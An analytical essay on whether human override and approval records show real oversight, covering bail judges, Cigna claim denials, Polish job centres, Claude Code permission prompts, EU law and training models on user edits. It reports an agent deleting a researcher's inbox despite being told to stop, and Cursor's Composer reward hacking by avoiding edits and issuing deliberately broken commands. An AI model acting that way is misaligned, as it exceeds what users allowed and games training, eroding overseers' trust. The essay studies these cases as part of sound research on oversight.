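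Making overrides take more effort should in theory make them more informative, because people won't bother to change something on a whim if they have to justify it. This is one explanation for why demand planners' large changes tended to be more reliable than their small ones. The child-welfare evidence is less encouraging. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case, and the likelihood ratio for flagged cases was about 1.3, compared with 2 for mid-range scores, where they needed no approval. The comparison is rough and few flags were wrong, but an approval step probably discourages some correct overrides as well as frivolous ones.

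Making overrides take more effort also selects for confident reviewers, who aren't always well informed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people underuse an AI's predictions when the AI is confident, mainly because they overestimate the accuracy of their own information. Reviewers who do this will be willing to fill in a form to explain an override that is wrong.

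Exposure to blame may affect the direction of overrides more than their frequency. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations protecting judges from blame when a released defendant goes on to offend. If so, a judge takes more personal risk by releasing someone against the algorithm's advice than by detaining them, since nobody will learn that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Overrides towards release should then be more informative, much as the British retailer's planners were more reliable when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. This is a conjecture, but a court with enough data could test it.

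Skill has the clearest support in the bail study, where it meant being able to tell relevant private information from irrelevant. An overseer can't identify the skilled judges without outcome data, because they had no more experience than the others and similar override rates. Only six of the 62 judges were in this group, so a log that pools all the judges' overrides will mostly reflect the other 56.

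The evidence that feedback on results builds that skill is poor. Outcome feedback made Green and Chen's participants worse at estimating risk. Demand planners see actual sales every month and still make many changes that don't help. The weaker judges overreacted to one vivid piece of bad news about a different defendant. A single outcome is mostly luck, and people tend to learn too much from it. Feedback is more useful to an overseer, who can combine hundreds of outcomes to find out whose overrides to trust.

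Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's output protects what a person knows from being overwritten. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams had access to a risk score but were told to look at it only after their first discussion. The study found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

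When teams disagreed with the score, they often cited information the tool couldn't have had. For example, someone had already referred the parents to a substance abuse counsellor, or the earlier allegations concerned a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. An overseer who read those reasons could check them. But the teams also explained away scores by guessing how the tool worked, and some wrongly believed that it used parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues saw no team question a score that agreed with its own view. Because the teams judged cases independently, the record included their mistakes as well as their knowledge.

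Many of the Allegheny call workers had learned to assess families from the raw records because they once worked without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after the tool arrived would do as well. If they wouldn't, the county's overrides could become less informative as experienced staff leave, even if the tool, the rules and the override rate stay the same.

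## What does a record of approvals prove?

An override rate can hold steady while human review gets much worse, because the rate depends on both how often the system is wrong and how well people check it. In a hypothetical example, two benefits offices each send out 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month, and the caseworker in each office changes 30 letters and approves the other 970.

| | First office | Second office |
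|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted with a wrong amount | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong letters the caseworker changed | 18 | 6 |
| Sound letters the caseworker changed | 12 | 24 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong amounts sent out | 2 | 200 |

The first office has a good system and a caseworker who checks the amounts. The second has a bad system and a caseworker who never opens an income file. She sometimes softens a letter's greeting, and six of the letters she edits this way happen to have a wrong amount, which she doesn't correct. A manager who compares the offices by override rate would find no difference.

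In general, if a share *q* of the outputs is faulty, and the reviewer overrides a share *h* of the faulty ones and a share *f* of the sound ones, the override rate is

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The log shows the manager the total but none of the three numbers behind it. A low override rate can result from a good system or from a reviewer who isn't paying attention. A high rate can result from a bad system or from a reviewer who makes unnecessary changes to have some influence on the result, as participants in the Zurich forecasting experiment may have done. To distinguish these cases, someone has to determine, independently of the reviewer, which outputs were wrong.

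### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Sometimes the time spent on a review is enough to show that nobody did one. In many US states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had its doctors sign such rejections in batches. An algorithm flagged claims for any test or procedure that was not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, the doctors denied the flagged claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

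That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details.

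Many of the denials may have been justified, since a test that doesn't fit the diagnosis can be a good reason not to pay. But any confidence in them has to come from the quality of Cigna's list, because a signature that takes 1.2 seconds adds nothing to it. A review that short shows that the doctor didn't read the file, but a ten-minute review doesn't show that the doctor did, since the file may have been open while the doctor was doing something else.

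### Overrides that never reached the log

From 2014 to 2019, counsellors in Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. About a third of people received the third profile, which shut them out of most of the help on offer. Counsellors could change the assigned profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once.

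These two figures give very different impressions of the same behaviour. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so if each person went through the process once, 0.58% is one or two changes per counsellor. An official who wanted to show that staff used their judgement could cite the 49.3%, and a critic could cite the 0.58%.

The low rate is poor evidence that counsellors agreed with the software. They had to justify each change in writing, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

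Counsellors had plenty of room to do so, because they chose 16 of the answers themselves from fixed options that the unemployed person never saw. One question was about why the person found it hard to take up work, and homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers. A counsellor in one office ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only real problem was that the person had no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score.

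Human judgement therefore shaped far more than 0.58% of the results, but staff exercised it before the software produced an output, so it never counted as an override. An analyst who reads only the override log would underestimate how much discretion staff had. She could also overestimate the software, since staff had steered it towards some of the profiles they accepted.

### Clicking "approve" for an AI agent

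Users of AI agents have given approvals on a much larger scale. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands, deleting files or sending messages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve or reject each command or file change before it went ahead. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

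A 97% approval rate matches the 3% override rate in the invented offices, and the same two explanations apply. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that any careful user would approve. Anthropic suspects that many people also approve by reflex.

To find out how well people check the prompts, an outside vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

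With these figures we can estimate how much an approval proves. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts, nearly all of which are presumably safe. The likelihood ratio for an approval is therefore about

0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89.

If one command in 100 is dangerous, learning that somebody approved it lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.9%. Late in a session, people approve dangerous commands at 98% of the rate for safe ones, so an approval hardly changes the estimate. A rejection is more informative, because overall people reject dangerous commands at about 4.5 times the rate for safe ones, but rejections are rare.

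This calculation combines figures from two groups. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users caught half of all dangerous commands, almost four times the testers' rate, an approval would only roughly halve the chance that a command was dangerous.

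Part of the problem is that approval prompts usually show the command instead of its effect on the user's files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything inside the script. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the approval process contributed to 105 of them. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust.

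People pay more attention when they can understand what they're judging. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some plan rejections must be matters of taste, because there are usually several good ways to write a program, so 39% isn't an error rate either. The gap does suggest that the same people read plans and skim commands.

Plain language doesn't entirely solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action separately still let 40.3% of the excessive ones through. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 prompts and more than a third of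 the actions were excessive. It is harder to stay alert for a single bad command among dozens of good ones.

Another group in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group had more control than the others but let about 60% of the excessive actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's design can't confirm this, because the groups differed in several ways at once, but the result is worrying for anyone who hopes extra controls will make users more vigilant.

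### Interrupting instead of approving

A user who stops approving actions one by one may still be overseeing the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

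Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing.

Users have to approve commands to get any work done, and they can do it without thinking. Interrupting is optional, so a user who does it has usually noticed something. If so, an overseer could learn more from a record of interruptions than from a much longer record of approvals.

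People also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, where more goes wrong. An interruption rate of 9% is therefore as ambiguous as an override rate, since it could mean more vigilant users or more problems.

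An interruption can also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Such cases may be unusual, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, but approval in advance matters most for those actions.

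Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who no longer do the work get out of practice, and they know less about where a task stands when they need to step in. As with the Allegheny call workers, people who start out with the tool might intervene less usefully than their predecessors, even if they intervene just as often.

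The intervention rate among Anthropic's own staff is easier to interpret. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent is therefore a more natural explanation than complacency, which the fall in interventions alone could not rule out. The success rate relies on Claude's own classification of the sessions, which is a weakness, but it was at least measured separately from the interventions.

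In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. The check blocks commands that look dangerous, and manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users see far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should deserve some thought. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It also argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on permission prompts supports it.

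### How the law tells real review from token review

European law already distinguishes reviewers who make decisions from those who only sign them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. The law allows exceptions, usually with safeguards. In 2021, a Dutch court found that the ride-hailing company Ola had made such decisions about its drivers, which entitled them to demand human intervention, give their point of view and appeal (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

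The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person to the decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that most AI systems probably fall outside the rule because a person plays some part, however small. If a token reviewer were enough to avoid Article 22, adding one would perversely remove the claimant's right to demand genuine human review.

Official guidance from Europe's data protection authorities is meant to prevent this. Slides on the Dutch law site Zwenneblog (2022) quote its test, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account when making the final decision. The person's involvement can't be merely symbolic. Under the guidance, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

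These other factors resemble the private information that makes an override informative. On this test, a caseworker who rewrites every greeting plays no more part in deciding the amount than one who changes nothing. A caseworker who opens the income file, redoes the sum and agrees with the system has reviewed the decision properly, even though the log shows no edits. An organisation that wants to prove real review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers read, how long they had and what they were allowed to change.

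The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this kind of evidence in April 2023. Uber had accused a group of drivers of fraud and closed their accounts without any personal contact (WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*). It told them that the decision was final (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). When the drivers asked for information about the decisions, Uber answered that people had been involved in making them. The court rejected this defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). In this and two related cases, the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about how Uber's and Ola's algorithms worked (Metikoš, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023).

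So courts can recognize when a reviewer is only nominal, but only after somebody sues. The drivers had a strong reason to sue because they had lost their income, but someone who receives €20 a month too little probably won't go to court.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, applies in advance to how companies build the system, whereas under Article 22 a court looks back at what a person did in a particular decision. Article 14 sensibly sets no quota for overrides, since staff could meet any quota with cosmetic changes. But it doesn't ensure that people who can intervene will do so. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules of this kind give little indication of whether overseers can realistically meet the demands at every decision.

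Article 14 takes effect for systems like the benefits example on 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 22 is the main European test of whether a human review of such a decision was real.

### Can a light edit remove an AI label?

Another provision of the AI Act, Article 50, might seem to reward cosmetic edits directly. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

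A publisher who thinks readers distrust AI labels has a reason to use this exemption, and an edit is convenient proof that it applies. If an editor reads an article closely and finds nothing to fix, the final text is identical to the draft, just as it would be if she had never opened it. Changing a few words leaves a trace in the version history. Careful and careless editors both have this incentive, so the trace can't be used to tell them apart.

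Still, the incentive to make token edits is fairly weak. The exemption doesn't require any change to the text, so a dated note of who reviewed it would serve the publisher better than a replaced adjective. Someone also has to accept editorial responsibility, which is harder to fake than an edit because that person or company will have to answer for false or defamatory statements. Article 50 gives publishers a reason to document review, but it is likely to lead to token edits only where they treat the version history as the documentation. The rule doesn't cover the caseworker's letters, since she isn't publishing them to inform the public.

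### Does a token reviewer make a bad system worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments are more willing to adopt a questionable algorithm if they can promise that a person will check it. On this account, a nominal review can do harm even if claimants in the second office get the same letters that a fully automated system would have sent. If people can't catch the algorithm's errors, the promise serves to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", as Green puts it in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote. It also lets an agency blame a wrong letter on the caseworker who approved it, although she had neither the time nor the information to do better.

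Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. An override rate wouldn't be enough evidence, since both invented offices could report the same rate.

A human reviewer arguably has some value that doesn't depend on how many errors she catches. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, write that a clear accountability structure has to establish who is answerable when a system's outputs lead to consequential action. If a named official has the power to change a decision, the claimant can write to her, and she can be made to explain herself before a tribunal. That matters even if she agrees with the system 99% of the time.

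The Cigna case is a hard test for this reply because the denial had a named reviewer and could be appealed. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received a denial signed by one of the company's medical directors for a $350 blood test. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no documented history of the deficiency the test was meant to detect. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid, but the outside decision came seven months after the test.

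The appeal eventually succeeded with the help of a reviewer who didn't work for Cigna, had the file and could overturn the result. The signature contributed little. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal such denials, so even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of the denials would stand. At the Polish job centres, unemployed people could not appeal against their profile at all.

Appeals can also give an overseer direct evidence of errors, which the approval log lacks, when an independent reviewer reverses a decision. But the people who appeal are an unusual group. Van Terheyden was a doctor who could argue with other doctors, while a claimant who doesn't know that her income file is out of date has no reason to appeal.

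Green's argument and the reply are compatible if they concern different kinds of reviewer. A reviewer with authority, time and access to the file provides accountability even if she rarely overrides anything, while one who only signs provides just the appearance of it. The two arguments still conflict over what an agency would do without the reviewer. If it would run the same algorithm unreviewed, even a weak reviewer is probably a small gain for the claimant. If the promise of review persuaded lawmakers to allow the algorithm, or keeps its decisions outside Article 22, a weak reviewer may leave the claimant worse off than having no reviewer would.

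## How are human edits turned into training data?

A manager who reads an override log can decide not to trust it. A developer can also use the log to train the system's next version. A formula then turns each edit into an adjustment to the model, without anyone having to ask why the caseworker made the edit.

Misra and colleagues describe a format in which each record holds a request *x*, the model's output *y* and the edited version *y′*. For the caseworker's third letter, *x* is the claimant's file with an instruction to draft a decision, *y* is the draft that offers €600, and *y′* is the letter she sent, which offers €780. The record has no field for whether €780 is the right amount. In an empty edit, *y′* is identical to *y*.

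### Three uses of the same letter

The simplest use is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes word by word and gives every possible next word a probability. The probability of the whole letter, π(*y′*|*x*), is the product of the probabilities of its words, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per word. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of log π(*y′*|*x*) over all the letters in the log, which makes the model more likely to write €780 for a similar file. If the letter has 150 words and the caseworker changed one, the other 149 terms mostly train the model to write what it would have written anyway.

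Imitation treats her letter as a model answer. Misra and colleagues point out that users may only partly improve a draft, in which case *y′* could still be far from the best letter. A more cautious reading is that *y′* is better than *y*, which makes every edit a preference pair. The developer can then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without first fitting a reward model. The loss for one letter, which training tries to make small, is

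−log σ( *β* log [π(*y′*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y′*|*x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)] ).

π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model that wrote the draft. The ratio on the left measures how much more likely the €780 letter has become since training began, and the ratio on the right does the same for the €600 letter. The function σ converts the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0 and σ gives 0.5. Training pushes σ towards 1 by making the €780 letter more likely relative to the €600 letter.

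The number *β* controls how far training can move the model from the original, and a smaller *β* lets it move much further. If *β* is 0.5, the €780 letter must become 81 times as likely as it was, relative to the €600 letter, before σ reaches 0.9. If *β* is 0.1, it must become about 3.5 billion times as likely. The formula ignores how much the caseworker changed, so her new greeting and her €180 correction each count as one pair.

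A developer can also treat editing as a penalty, by fitting a second model to predict the edit cost of a draft and then training the letter-writing model to produce drafts with a low predicted cost, while also penalizing it for straying from the original model. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues count the edit cost in words and divide it by the length of the draft. Correcting the amount in a 150-word letter therefore has an edit cost of 1/150, or about 0.007. Replacing five words of the stiff greeting has an edit cost of 0.033, five times as high, even though the wrong amount would have cost the claimant €180 a month.

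The three uses differ most on the letters the caseworker leaves unedited. Imitation trains the model to copy its own draft. In DPO, the two halves of the formula always cancel, so the letter has no effect on training. Under the edit penalty, the draft gets a penalty of zero, the best possible score. Suppose the caseworker in the made-up office corrects 30 of 1,000 letters, misses 20 wrong ones and makes no cosmetic changes. DPO would learn from only the 30 corrected letters, while imitation would learn from all 1,000, including 970 unedited drafts. The 20 wrong letters she missed would become examples to copy under imitation and get perfect scores under the edit penalty.

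### What has to be true of the people who edit

Misra and colleagues prove that these methods can work, using two assumptions about users. Write *q*(*y′*|*x*, *y*) for the probability that a user who sees the draft *y* changes it to *y′*, and π\* for the best model. The balance equation requires that

*q*(*y′*|*x*, *y*) / *q*(*y*|*x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′*|*x*) / π\*(*y*|*x*).

People change *y* to *y′* more often than *y′* to *y*, in proportion to how much better *y′* is. If the best model would write the €780 letter nine times as often as the €600 letter, caseworkers must be nine times as likely to change €600 to €780 as the reverse. They may make mistakes, as long as this ratio holds.

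This assumption is what justifies DPO. A pair of letters can enter the log in two ways: the model drafts €600 and someone changes it to €780, or the model drafts €780 and someone changes it to €600. If the model drafts €600 far more often, €780 might seem to win most comparisons for that reason alone. Under the balance equation, the model's drafting habits cancel out. The share of these pairs in which *y′* is the edited version is

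σ( [*c*(*x*, *y*) − *c*(*x*, *y′*)] / *β* ),

where *c* is the average edit cost that a draft attracts. The share depends only on the difference in quality between the two letters. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and DPO relies on it. Developers usually get their pairs by sampling both responses from the model. Here a person made one response out of the other, so the usual justification doesn't carry over and Misra and colleagues had to supply a new one.

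In this argument, the "best" model, π\*, is just the original model reweighted to favour drafts with a low edit cost. The proofs are therefore about letters that users would leave mostly unchanged, which are the correct letters only if users reliably change the incorrect ones.

The reweighting also has an odd consequence when two greetings attract equally little editing but the original model writes the formal one ten times as often as the warm one. The balance equation then requires users to change warm greetings to formal ones ten times as often as the reverse. No real caseworker's taste follows the model's habits so closely. The equation does hold exactly in a toy example from Misra and colleagues, in which the user either chooses the best response immediately or picks one at random.

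The other assumption is that every edit has some minimum chance of reaching the best output, *y*\*:

*q*(*y*\*|*x*, *y*) ≥ γ<sub>min</sub>(*x*) > 0.

However bad the draft, the user might fix it completely in one go. The chance can be small, and it can differ between requests.

Together with the balance equation, this means that edits move the outputs steadily towards the best model. Misra and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, which is 0 if two models write every letter equally often and 1 if they never write the same letter. If the drafts are at a distance *d* from the best model, the edited letters are at a distance of at most (1 − γ<sub>min</sub>)*d*. With a minimum chance of 0.3, a gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.56 or less after one round of edits. If the developer then trains a new model that reproduces the edited letters perfectly, and users edit its drafts, the gap falls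 to 0.39 or less. With a minimum chance of 0.01, halving the gap could take up to 69 rounds.

A developer who trains once on an existing log gets only one such round. Misra and colleagues' theorem for imitation therefore includes an error that more data can't remove, and the size of that error depends on how often users stop editing before the letter is as good as it could be. DPO doesn't have this error, because it uses the direction of the edits and can go further than the users did. But it needs a log whose pairs cover the kinds of letters that the trained model might write.

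The theorem for the edit penalty requires neither assumption about users. This is only a modest advantage, because the goal is a low edit cost and the log records edit costs directly. The method works best when edit costs are easy to predict and the original model at least sometimes writes letters that users leave unedited.

### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on two writing tasks, summaries and emails, adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). A language model, rather than people, edited the drafts to fit a list of preferences that varied with the kind of source text and was hidden from the model in training. For example, one preference was for a professional greeting and closing in emails that reported to superiors.

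A "strong" user edited each draft to meet every preference on the list, while a "weak" user edited it to meet only some of them. For each kind of user, the researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, all drafted by a small Llama model. They tested the trained models on 200 new requests, always with a strong user. The table gives the average edit cost, where 1 means that the user made as many word changes as the draft had words.

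| Training method | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Picking among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The imitation results roughly match the theory. On summaries, training on strong edits cut the edit cost by over 40%, while training on weak edits barely reduced it, since a model that copies half-finished edits produces half-finished summaries. The DPO results on emails also fit the theory, because DPO did equally well with either kind of user.

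DPO's results on summaries are harder to explain. It did worse after strong edits than after weak ones, and after strong edits it did worse than no training. This may be partly because the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers handled this by cutting off the repetition. DPO's lead over imitation after weak edits is also uncertain for summaries. The imitation result varied a lot across three runs, and when the researchers used a different language model as the test user, the two methods nearly tied at 0.77 and 0.78, though DPO stayed ahead for emails.

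Adding the two losses worked much better on summaries than using either alone. In the last row, the system keeps all the trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts users edit least. It was not the best in any column, but its worst-case shortfall was slightly smaller than the others'. The researchers did not train with the edit penalty, because it was too hard to implement, so its theorem has not been tested experimentally.

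A weak edit in these tests fixes only some of the problems, but it does improve the text. If the list includes bullet points, brevity and parallel structure, the weak user may only shorten the summary, which still brings it closer to what the strong user wants. The tests also targeted only style, so an edit that changed the tone was a correction by definition. No simulated user softened a greeting while leaving a wrong amount in place, or slightly raised a correct amount. The experiments therefore compare thorough editing with lazy editing and do not test cosmetic edits.

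### Writing the preference down

Gao and colleagues used edits without changing the model. After each substantial edit, their system prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains it, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone", and stores the description. When a similar request comes in, the system retrieves descriptions from the closest past cases and adds them to the prompt. If the user hardly edits a draft, the system keeps the preference it used for that draft, so a near-empty edit counts as confirmation.

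The method avoids training a separate model for every user, which is expensive and can undo the safety testing that the original model went through. With GPT-4 simulating the user, the method reduced the total amount of editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. In a small check with real people, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred the method's output to that of the best alternative in 73% of them.

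Anyone can read what the system has learned, which makes this approach attractive for oversight. If the caseworker's €6 nudges led it to store "prefers slightly higher amounts", a manager could spot the sentence and delete it. Imitation or DPO would spread the same lesson across billions of numbers inside the model. The descriptions weren't very accurate, though. For summaries, the inferred preference most resembled the correct one of five hidden lists in only about half of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

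### Editors who are paid to correct

Developers also hire people to edit, which gives them more control over what an edit means. For Llama 3, annotators compared two responses, rated how strongly they preferred one, and could then improve the preferred response by editing it or telling the model what to fix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that part of the resulting data has three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last. The developers also discarded comparisons in which the annotator saw little difference between the two original responses. Logs of user edits don't include these preference ratings, so developers can't easily drop edits that the users thought trivial.

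NVIDIA went further in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and separated criticism from editing. Three to five annotators commented on each response, then different annotators edited it to address those comments. The editors also had to summarise their changes. A language model compared each summary with the comments, and the researchers dropped any comment that the editor seemed to have ignored. This produced 14,461 responses with edits and the reasons for them.

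Even so, early in the project many editors ignored the comments and made whatever changes they thought were needed. The researchers had those tasks redone and kept the original attempts as examples of bad edits. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors deleted text because it takes less effort than writing it.

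These paid workers had written instructions about what to fix, but they still drifted towards their own taste. The researchers could find the bad edits only by comparing them with the comments. Users may care more about the result, but a user who wants her letter to sound right will edit for sound. Annotators' edits address what the developer asked about, if somebody checks them, whereas users edit for whatever they want at the time.

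Wang and colleagues also had a problem with small edits when they trained a model to improve responses using comments on them. After training only to imitate human edits, the model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. They think this happened because human editors keep most of the original words, so copying everything gets most words right. They then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged copy or a bad edit. After a further round of training with that reward model, the editing model stopped returning responses unchanged.

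### What makers of coding tools learn from

Coding assistants collect far more feedback from users. CodeBuddy, made by the Chinese company Tencent Cloud, suggests code at the cursor as a programmer types. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained it by imitation. Their system waits until the programmer moves on from a place where a suggestion could go, then records the code there as *y′*, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, rewrote it or typed everything by hand. Another language model trims the code to the length of a sensible suggestion, and further checks remove invalid code and sensitive data such as passwords.

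Over five months of refinements to this process, with 50,000 examples in the main training set, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among customers outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These gains are large, but accepting more code isn't quite the same as getting better code. Dong, Liang and colleagues deliberately gave little weight to standard programming tests. They call the final code "irrefutable ground truth" but later concede that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack.

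They also had to decide how often to train the model on cases where it should suggest nothing. At this scale, one such example for every ten with code worked best, and more made the model offer suggestions too rarely. The developer of a letter-writing system has to make a similar decision about unchanged letters. If 970 of 1,000 letters are unchanged, the log doesn't show how many of them to train on.

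Cursor, another coding tool, turns what users do into a reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can retrain and release its Composer model as often as every five hours. In a trial, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The model also found ways to score well without helping. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Without a fix, edits would have become steadily rarer. At another point, it deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded examples with broken commands. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the reward. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation,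 which is plausible for programmers, who usually find out when code doesn't run.

Other developers use acceptance as a label. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) trains models that decide when to show a suggestion, counting accepted suggestions as good and both rejected and ignored ones as bad. But a programmer may ignore a good suggestion because it arrived while she was thinking about something else. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared at once, 15.4% when the tool waited for a fixed time, and 18.6% when the wait adapted to their behaviour. A model trained on the first phase would have learned that nearly all of its suggestions were bad. The tool went through these phases one after another, so other changes may explain some of the threefold difference, but probably not all of it.

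GitHub separates training its code editing model from measuring how users react to it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that first learns to imitate recorded programming sessions, which a language model has filtered by 14 criteria. A language model then grades the model's suggestions to produce the reward. Afterwards, the company compares versions of the product in randomised trials. It counts how many suggestions users accept, dismiss or ignore, and measures how much accepted code remains after 30 seconds and after five minutes. It doesn't rely on any single measure, because a tool that shows more suggestions can get more acceptances while also interrupting people more.

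One of these trials left the model unchanged and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. A developer who had trained the model to avoid dismissals would have penalized it for a fault in the interface.

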